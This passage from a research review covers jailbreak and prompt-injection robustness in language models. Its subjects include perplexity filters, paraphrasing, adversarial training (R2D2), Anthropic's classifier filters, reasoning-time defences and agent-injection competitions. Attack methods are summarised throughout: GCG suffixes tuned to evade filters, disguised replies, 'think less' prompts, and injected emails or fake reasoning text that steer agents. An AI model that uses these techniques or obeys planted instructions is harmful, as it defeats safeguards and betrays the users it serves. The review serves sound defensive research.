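A model's robustness on one benchmark also barely predicted its robustness on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.05 between the published losses. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, because each benchmark had only 25 tasks. The alterations were not jailbreaks and were not chosen to defeat a particular model, so the experiment is closer to distribution shift than to an attack. The result also weakens any assumption that ANLI's close link to capability holds for every kind of altered text.

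### Better predictors of jailbreaks

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used 79 models' replies to a small sample of prompts to predict how vulnerable each model was to jailbreaks. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the already-tested models whose replies were most similar to each new model's, and used those models' attack success rates as an estimate. They combined this estimate with the attack success rate for the new model on the sample.

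Using 50 of the 2,622 prompts, the combined method scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.25. In a separate check of the similarity method alone, harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. A model's everyday replies therefore contain information about its weaknesses, but researchers can use it only by comparing those replies with the replies of models they have already attacked. The method predicts success rates for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and the 0.94 comes from a judge that counted nearly any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

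A model's resistance to jailbreaks depends partly on its safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), replacing the safety data lowered the average vulnerability of one group of small models from 0.49 to 0.25, although the researchers had predicted a rise. Even models with the same training were vulnerable to different prompts, so two models can have the same attack success rate and still need different jailbreaks.

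## Defences carried over from classifiers to chat models

Researchers were trying to make classifiers harder to fool years before anyone had to protect a chat assistant. For image classifiers, adversarial training held up best, while attackers repeatedly broke filters meant to detect altered images. The first broad test on chat models, in 2023, found the reverse. A simple filter stopped almost every automated attack, and a low-compute form of adversarial training did almost nothing. Stronger attacks have since defeated many chat-model filters too, but companies now use far more capable filters, and the best-protected assistants take much longer to jailbreak than they used to.

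### Small gains for BERT and RoBERTa

Wang and colleagues used AdvGLUE to test three training methods that were meant to make models more robust: SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT. All three disturb the model's word embeddings. Let e be the embeddings of a training text, y its correct label and L the loss. The program looks for the small shift δ that hurts the model most, then adjusts the model to do well despite it. In the basic version, training minimises

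average over all texts of max L(f(e + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and ε is the largest shift allowed. FreeLB stays close to this version. SMART penalises the model when a small shift changes its output, and InfoBERT adds terms that discourage the model from relying on easily disturbed features.

Embeddings vary continuously, so a few gradient steps are enough to find a harmful shift. But a shifted embedding usually doesn't match any real word, and swapping one word for another may move the embedding much further than ε.

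| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 |
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 |

Even the best result, SMART's gain of 3.5 points on RoBERTa, depends on one of the five tasks. On RTE, an inference task with only 304 test examples, accuracy rose from 45% to 70%. The average over the other four tasks fell from 51.4 to 49.5.

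Training RoBERTa with FreeLB barely changed its average score on AdvGLUE, but some individual scores rose or fell a lot. The model did worse on four of the five kinds of word-level attack, while its score on one set of human-written templates rose from 38% to 67%. Wang and colleagues called the improvements incremental. Since AdvGLUE is a fixed test, a new attack on the retrained models might have erased even these improvements. Someone reading these results in 2022 would have expected adversarial training to do little for chat models.

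### Blocking improbable text

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested three families of defence from image research on chat models: detection, rewriting of the input and adversarial training. The attack was GCG, a suffix search that had appeared that summer. The search had used Vicuna and Guanaco to find suffixes 20 tokens long.

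GCG's suffixes read as gibberish, so a language model gives each token a low probability. The detector uses this to score a prompt of n tokens:

−(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)].

The filter computes the logarithm of a prompt's perplexity and blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among a collection of plain harmful requests, so that only an adversarial suffix would trigger the filter.

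A long prompt can hide a short suffix from a filter that averages over the whole text. Suppose each ordinary token has a probability of 1 in 20, which adds 3.0 to the sum, and each suffix token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which adds 9.2. A prompt with 180 ordinary tokens and a 20-token suffix then averages only 3.6. A second version of the filter therefore scores the text in windows of ten tokens, and a window inside the suffix would score 9.2.

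The basic filter caught every attack on four of the five models and 99% on the fifth, and the windowed filter caught them all. But on average, the basic filter also blocked 6% of ordinary prompts, and the windowed filter blocked 9%. Few people would use an assistant that refused harmless requests this often, so Jain and colleagues suggested sending suspicious prompts to further checks instead of refusing them.

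They also tried to beat their own filter. An attacker who knows about it can search for a suffix that minimises

(1 − α) × (loss for the harmful reply) + α × (log perplexity),

where α sets how much the suffix has to look like normal text. At α = 0.1, nearly all suffixes passed the basic filter but most failed the windowed one. At higher values, the attack worked no better than the plain request. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped the attacker somewhat. The success rate without a filter rose from 32% to 52%, and the share of suffixes that passed the windowed filter rose from 17% to 32%.

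An image attacker, who can adjust pixels gradually instead of swapping whole tokens, would probably have met both goals quickly. A single gradient step may be enough to fool an image classifier, while the token search in this experiment used 513,000 model evaluations. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an image attack. If few token sequences work at all, very few will also look natural.

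The defender had this advantage because the search program was weak. Jain and colleagues studied only attacks made by a program, but people can write jailbreaks in fluent English, which a perplexity filter is not designed to block.

### Rewriting the prompt

Another defence has a second model paraphrase each prompt before it reaches the assistant. A good paraphrase keeps the request and drops the gibberish. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT as the paraphraser and measured how often three models complied with harmful requests.

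| Model | Plain request | With suffix | Suffix, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped Alpaca little because Alpaca complied with almost any request even without the suffix. Alpaca's small improvement came from cases where ChatGPT refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, so Alpaca received the refusal instead of the prompt.

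Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by roughly 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. An attacker with access to the paraphraser's weights can also exploit the defence. Using Llama 2 as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it output a ten-token attack string exactly. They expected this to be much harder if a company kept its paraphraser secret.

A milder defence splits tokens at random, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Models still understand ordinary text fairly well when it is split this way, and researchers hoped the splitting would disrupt attack suffixes that depend on exact tokens. At the best setting, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but a third model, Falcon, didn't benefit. Vicuna also complied with 11% of harmful requests without a suffix, up from 6%, apparently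 because its safety training had covered only normally split text.

### Adversarial training, cheap and expensive

Proper adversarial training creates new attacks against the model as it learns. A single GCG suffix attack could take hours, so Jain and colleagues instead mixed human-written harmful prompts from Ganguli and colleagues' collection into the training data, at a rate of one in five, and paired them with refusals. GCG succeeded 96% of the time against a model with normal training and 95% to 96% of the time against the models trained with the added prompts. When they also trained the model to make the harmful replies less likely, it began answering nearly everything by repeating words such as "cannot".

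The failure says little about adversarial training itself, because the model never saw a suffix during training. Mazeika and colleagues ran the fuller version a few months later. To make it affordable, they kept a pool of 180 attacks and went on improving them instead of starting again each time. Each of the 500 training steps worked as follows:

1. Draw eight attacks from the pool and improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
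2. Train the model to make the harmful opening less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
3. Train it on ordinary conversations too, so that it stays useful.

Every 50 steps, they replaced a fifth of the pool with fresh attacks. Training took 16 hours on eight graphics processors. They called the method R2D2 and compared the trained model with Zephyr, which has the same base model but was not trained to avoid harm. The figures are attack success rates over all of HarmBench's text requests.

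| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

The training also protected against some attacks it had not included, but it gave little protection against PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to how little those two resemble GCG. A more specific explanation is that the training may have taught the model to refuse openly worded requests whatever text surrounds them, which would be useful but narrow. This fits the table, because GCG and the templates leave the harmful request in the prompt word for word, while PAIR and TAP have a language model rewrite it. Howe and colleagues' classifiers had a similar limit, since training on suffixes did not protect them from the same kind of string at the start of a text.

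The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for another model built on the same base. That is a moderate loss, though the models also differed in the rest of their training.

FreeLB and R2D2 are both called adversarial training, but they have different aims. Mazeika and colleagues explain that the older kind, such as FreeLB, smooths a model so that small changes to its input don't change its answer, while the newer kind, such as R2D2, restricts what the model will write, whatever the input. Still, researchers could have anticipated from experience with BERT that gains against one attack might not extend to another.

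### A warning from image research

Nicholas Carlini spent years breaking other people's defences for image classifiers. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that researchers in the field had written about 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. With one defence from a leading security conference, attacking the classifier made it more accurate. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

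He feared that language-model researchers would repeat this history with worse tools. He could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, but he doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. He also said that text may be easier to defend than images because it gives an attacker far fewer options.

Schwinn and colleagues gave the same warning in 2023, with a defence published a month after GCG as their example. The defence, by another team, checks every stretch of a prompt separately, so that adding a suffix cannot hide a harmful request. Its mathematical guarantee covers only prompts that contain a recognisably harmful request. In less than a day, Schwinn and colleagues reworded a request so that no stretch of it looked harmful, then used GCG to find a suffix that still drew a harmful reply. They did not run a full evaluation, because the defence's code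 was not yet public.

Schwinn and others returned to the subject in 2025 in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Image researchers could catch a faulty test by letting the attacker change the picture without limit. If the attack still failed, the attack was faulty. This check doesn't work for chat models, since automated attacks often fail even with no limit on the prompt. Puzzles with known solutions, like those Carlini and colleagues built for GPT-2, are a partial substitute.

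### Twelve defences and stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, tested the warning in 2025 on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and let the attacker use a lot of computation.

Against two defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt, a fixed set of prompt injections had success rates as low as 1%. An adaptive search raised the rates above 95%. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request tested.

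Four of the defences were filters, and three were BERT-type classifiers fine-tuned to recognise malicious prompts. The search used the filter's confidence score after each attempt, the same kind of feedback that TextFooler had used on film reviews. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful prompts looked like routine office instructions, so a stricter filter would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text.

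More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. In the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search, the people succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because it counts a scenario as broken if any one of them succeeded.

The warning was right for these twelve defences. Filters had looked strong in 2023 mainly because the search programs of the time were poor at writing natural text. By 2025, attackers could have a language model write it. But Nasr and colleagues tested only whether each defence could be broken at all. They deliberately ignored how much work a successful attack takes, which a company also needs to know, and they accept that filters are still useful against casual attackers.

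### Guarding the whole conversation

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers that act as filters and are separate from the assistant. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the reply as the assistant writes it and can stop it partway. To train them, the developers write plain-language rules about what is forbidden and allowed, and a language model uses the rules to generate examples. The training data also includes a lot of harmless text, which reduces false alarms.

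*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found ways around the pair of classifiers. Some scattered a request through harmless material. Others got the assistant to reply in disguised terms that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Both methods exploited an output classifier that checked the reply without the prompt, so Anthropic built one that checks the two together.

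To save computation, the newest version starts with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the assistant has already computed while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged one in 2,000 queries. The 2023 perplexity filter had blocked about one in eleven ordinary prompts.

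Anthropic paid people to attack each version by finding a single method that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
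| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions in that much detail. The ranking of the four systems is less certain than these results suggest. If the last system were as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and they would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The prizes and the questions also changed between rounds. Outside experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although the paid attackers had found none.

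### The label flip returns

A filter of this kind has two labels, and the attacker needs it to choose the wrong one. Let C be the filter's label for a prompt p and its reply L(p). A jailbreak for the request g now has to satisfy two conditions at once:

J(L(p); g) = 1 and C(p, L(p)) = "harmless".

The first condition is the old definition of a jailbreak. The second is a label flip, because a conversation that meets the first condition should be labelled "harmful".

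The conversation doesn't have to resemble any original text, but the reply still has to contain the information the attacker wants, just as the message from Gilmer and colleagues' spammer had to carry the advertisement. An attacker who uses a disguise to fool the filter may get a much worse answer. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions while using two of the disguises that attackers had tried, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

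The earlier work on classifiers is more relevant to these filters than to the assistants behind them. The nearest precedent is the BERT filter that Dinan and colleagues repeatedly tested and retrained. Anthropic's filters have gone through a similar cycle but use a far more capable model than BERT. Automated attacks now work against such filters too. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

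### Hours and dollars

The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some systems now take longer to jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. His team needed about six hours in May 2026 to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

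The protection varies by subject and by model. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. This would be expected if companies aim their best filters at a few subjects, as Anthropic did with weapons. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A separate filter can't protect a downloaded model, because the user can run the model without it.

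General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. If Davies is right, much of the recent progress comes from systems built around the models, and studies of model size don't measure those systems.

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. It jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

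The $14,000 figure applies only to the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and a better method could cost less. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to hacking. Such a narrow jailbreak would not count as universal, but it may be enough for an attacker with one purpose.

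## Attacker ability and reasoning time as missing variables

TextFooler used the same search procedure against every model, and BERT used as much computation on an altered review as on an unaltered one of the same length. When people wrote the attacks, as in Adversarial NLI, researchers did not deliberately vary the attackers' skill. Language models can now write jailbreaks for chat models, so attacks may improve as models do, and reasoning models can spend more or less computation on a prompt before answering.

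### Matching attackers with targets

Panfilov and colleagues had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The study covered 29 targets and four kinds of attack, and in all four the attacking model wrote the prompts, much as in PAIR. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law.

More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target's exam score passed the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues therefore modelled success as a function of the gap between the two. Let a be the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions. Then

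gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

and

logit(success) = k × gap + b.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. It stretches the top of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. The slope k sets how much the gap between the two models' scores matters, and b sets the success rate when the scores are equal.

The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Between equals the gap is 0, so logit(success) is −0.79 and the attack works about 31% of the time. If the attacker scores 0.62 and the target 0.80, their logits are 0.49 and 1.39, which makes the gap −0.90. Then

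logit(success) = 1.73 × (−0.90) − 0.79 ≈ −2.35,

or a success rate of about 9%. The same formula gives these rates for other pairs:

| Target's score | Attacker at 0.62 | Attacker at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 51% | 83% |
| 0.62 | 31% | 68% |
| 0.80 | 9% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 10% |

A target that scores 0.80 looks more than three times as vulnerable when its attacker also scores 0.80 as when the attacker scores 0.62. If a study tries one attacking model on larger and larger targets, the success rate may therefore fall because the targets have become more capable than the attacker, and a better attacker might raise it again. Perez and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by having Gopher attack a chatbot built on Gopher. Ren and colleagues found a weak trend for more capable chat models to be slightly easier to jailbreak, but they used prompts prepared in advance, so no attacker was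 adapting to the target.

Early Llama models were exceptions to the pattern. A formula whose only inputs are two exam scores can account for safety work like Meta's on Llama 2 only through b. This gives developers a reason not to rely on general ability alone for safety.

Attack success also correlated with high scores on the social-science parts of the exam. This would make sense if jailbreaking by conversation depends partly on persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues want developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

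### Forecasting human attackers

A person's ability stays roughly fixed while models improve. If the same formula applies to people, human red-teamers will succeed less and less often, as in the column for an attacker at 0.62.

This forecast is an extrapolation, because all the attackers in the experiment were language models. Applying the formula to a person requires giving that person an exam score and assuming that it indicates the same attacking ability as it would in a model. But someone who has spent years breaking chat models may know little law or chemistry and still be a far better attacker than a model with the same score. People also share methods and can work on one target for days. If they use a language model to help, the attacker's ability is no longer fixed. The forecast also covers future targets, which may be stronger than any in the data.

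Evidence for the forecast is mixed so far. Britain's AI Security Institute has needed longer to jailbreak some newer systems, which fits the forecast, but Davies attributes the extra time to work on safeguards rather than to greater general ability.

The formula doesn't cover gradient-based attacks. GCG has no exam score, and its search doesn't depend on understanding the request or persuading anyone. A target that knows more chemistry isn't necessarily harder to attack this way. The formula may be informative about a closed assistant that people can reach only by typing, but it is much less informative about a model whose weights anyone can download.

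### More time to reason

OpenAI's o1 models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their developers can adjust how much they write. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether more reasoning makes o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them about the attacks in advance.

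Some of the clearest results came from arithmetic problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags and then gave it a problem to solve. The attacker could write almost anything between the tags. The goal was to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. One attack filled the space with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a language model wrote an attack and revised it after each failure, up to 25 times. Larger attacks worked better, but at any given size, the success rate fell towards zero as the target model reasoned for longer.

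When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, attacks succeeded more often at first as the model reasoned longer, then less often. With very little reasoning, the model apparently couldn't follow the attacker's instructions well enough to produce the wrong number. Small models that misread a disguised request look safe for much the same reason.

These tasks are closer to label flips than to jailbreaks, because each problem has one right answer that nothing between the tags should change. The same is true of a test in which the model looked up a fact on a web page containing the attacker's instructions to output "COMPROMISED". More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

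Zaremba and colleagues also let the attacker adjust embeddings directly, as Schwinn and colleagues had done with Llama 2. With several unrestricted embeddings, the attack quickly reached nearly 100% success, and some embeddings grew to more than a thousand times the normal length. When the team capped the length, extra reasoning helped the model resist in most cases, but an attacker with enough embeddings still did well at every level of reasoning they tried.

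### People against o1-preview

For a test closer to real jailbreaking, forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They tried to get erotic or extremist content, or help with illegal acts or self-harm. They faced the levels in random order, without knowing which was which. The team collected 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried each prompt on the other four.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
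|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

About one attempt in 11 succeeded at the lowest reasoning level, compared with about one in 23 at the highest. The increase in reasoning roughly halved an attacker's chance of success on each attempt, a real gain but much smaller than the fall towards zero in the arithmetic tests. Each average is based on only 20 successes, too few to rank the middle three levels.

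The success rates for prompts from other levels probably overstate the benefit of longer reasoning a little, because each level was tested on a different set of 80 prompts. The lowest level was tested only on prompts that had succeeded against longer reasoning, and the highest only on prompts that had succeeded against shorter reasoning. If longer reasoning makes a model harder to break, the prompts that succeed against it are likely to be stronger. The differences among the top three levels are about one prompt each.

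### Where reasoning did not help

Zaremba and colleagues also had a language model reword harmful requests from the StrongREJECT dataset until one got a useful answer. This attacker succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the target model reasoned. It usually started by removing any sign of bad intent, for instance by turning a request for help in hiding something into a general question about privacy tools.

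The team attributes this result to the judge. Much of the information had both good and bad uses, and a general answer to an innocent question may not break OpenAI's rules even if the judge counts it as help with the original request. In one of their examples, the model declined to explain how to plagiarise without getting caught, but gave an answer that was mostly common knowledge when asked how people had done it in the past. The explanation is reasonable, but it means this experiment can't show how robust the model was.

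More reasoning improved robustness almost steadily against a fixed set of 35 published jailbreaks. The team applied every jailbreak to each of 60 harmful requests and scored the worst tenth of the replies, a stricter measure than averaging all of them. These jailbreaks could not change in response to a refusal, so the difference between this result and the one for reworded requests may come from the attacker's freedom to adapt in the latter, as well as from the judge.

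According to Zaremba and colleagues, a safe reply requires a clear rule and a model that knows the rule, can tell instructions from other text, and applies the rule correctly to the case at hand. They say their experiments address only the last of these requirements. A model that reasons longer about a vague rule may still not give the answer the rule's writers wanted.

Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. A "think less" prompt made o1-mini cut its reasoning short, and attacks then succeeded more often. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Asking for more reasoning helps on average, but at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in a typical case, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

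Two later papers help explain when the method works. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that extra reasoning also protected smaller open models against prompt injection and attempts to extract secrets. But extra reasoning made the models less robust if the attacker could read it, presumably because a longer text has more places where a secret could appear. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation increased robustness most in models that were already robust, and that model size didn't explain the pattern. It proposes that a model can reason its way to a safe answer only if the parts of the attack resemble the model's training data.

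### Instructions hidden in data

Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted two public competitions that tested models acting as agents. In the first, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), people could attack either as the user or through instructions hidden in material the agent would read. The second, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), allowed only hidden instructions. In nearly all of its scenarios, attackers also had to keep the agent's final message to the user from revealing what had happened.

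| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |

A hidden instruction differs from a jailbreak because the user is honest and the instruction may be harmless in itself. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A model that looks for dangerous requests would miss this instruction, because users often ask assistants to mark emails as read and this one is wrong only because it comes from the marketing email's sender.

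Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore doesn't directly prepare it for this attack. The model has to treat the email as material to read, not as instructions to follow. Prompt injection also has a right answer, which is to do what the user asked as if the planted text weren't there. In this respect, it is more like the older attacks that added an irrelevant sentence to a classifier's input than a jailbreak is.

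In the first competition, hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. These rates are higher than the ones in the table because they are per user session, not per attempt. Hidden instructions also succeeded more often for every type of goal that was attacked both ways. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% for hidden instructions and 4.2% for direct attacks. For forbidden content, which is closest to an ordinary jailbreak, they were 15.9% and 4.8%.

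In the second competition, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used software tools (4.8%), followed by those that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) and those that wrote code (2.5%). Attackers could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages they would rarely have outside a competition. But each attack had only one turn to work, so attackers could not overcome an agent's resistance over a long exchange.

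A determined attacker can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. The first competition's organisers collected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With a single attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. After 10 to 100 attacks, most models had failed in nearly all scenarios.

### Ability and reasoning in the competitions

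Neither competition showed a consistent link between general ability and robustness. In the first, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but differed considerably in how easy they were to attack. GPT-4.5, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not proportionally harder to break. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a graduate-level science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2.

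This is weaker evidence against Panfilov and colleagues' pattern than it first seems. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between a model's ability and attack success, so more capable models tended to be harder to attack. With 13 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 in either direction to be unlikely by chance, so the competition could easily have missed a moderate effect. Within the Claude 4.5 family, attack success fell from 1.3% on Haiku to 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus, the most capable of the three. Differences in training between companies may hide a similar trend among the other models.

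The attackers also differed in ability, and neither competition controlled for this. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single participant. In the most successful group, one person told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and succeeded with minor variations of this in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An average over hundreds of participants is a poor measure of what someone like that could do to a particular model.

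Attacks that beat robust models also worked on many other models. The 44 successful attacks collected against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a much easier target, worked on Opus. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks that worked on weak ones could badly underestimate the risk.

The evidence on reasoning is weaker. In the first competition, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning barely changed o3-mini's robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the most robust models in the competition, and o3-mini was among the most vulnerable to attacks made for other models. These results fit the idea that reasoning helps robust models most, but two models are not much support for it.

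The contrast with Zaremba and colleagues' web-page test may come from differences in the attacks. Their planted instruction was to give a single word unrelated to the question, which a model that reasons about its task has a good chance of noticing. Competition participants could make an instruction look like part of the agent's job. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing, such as inserting a security hole while fixing a bug.

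Their competition provided little evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the organisers had switched it off for ten of the 13 models. The three exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest to attack, but that model differs from the others in many ways besides reasoning. In the most direct comparison, the team later ran 2,449 of the successful attacks on two versions of Kimi K2. The attacks worked 35% of the time on the version without reasoning and 30% on the version with it. The benefit of reasoning could be larger than this, since some of the attacks were chosen because they had succeeded against the reasoning version, and none because they had succeeded against the other. But the reasoning version had also had further training, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone.

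The most successful strategy in the second competition was to plant text that imitated the model's own reasoning, as though the model had already considered and approved the action. This worked in 4.3% of attempts. It isn't clear whether the strategy is more or less effective against a model while it is reasoning, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to run their next competition with reasoning both on and off.
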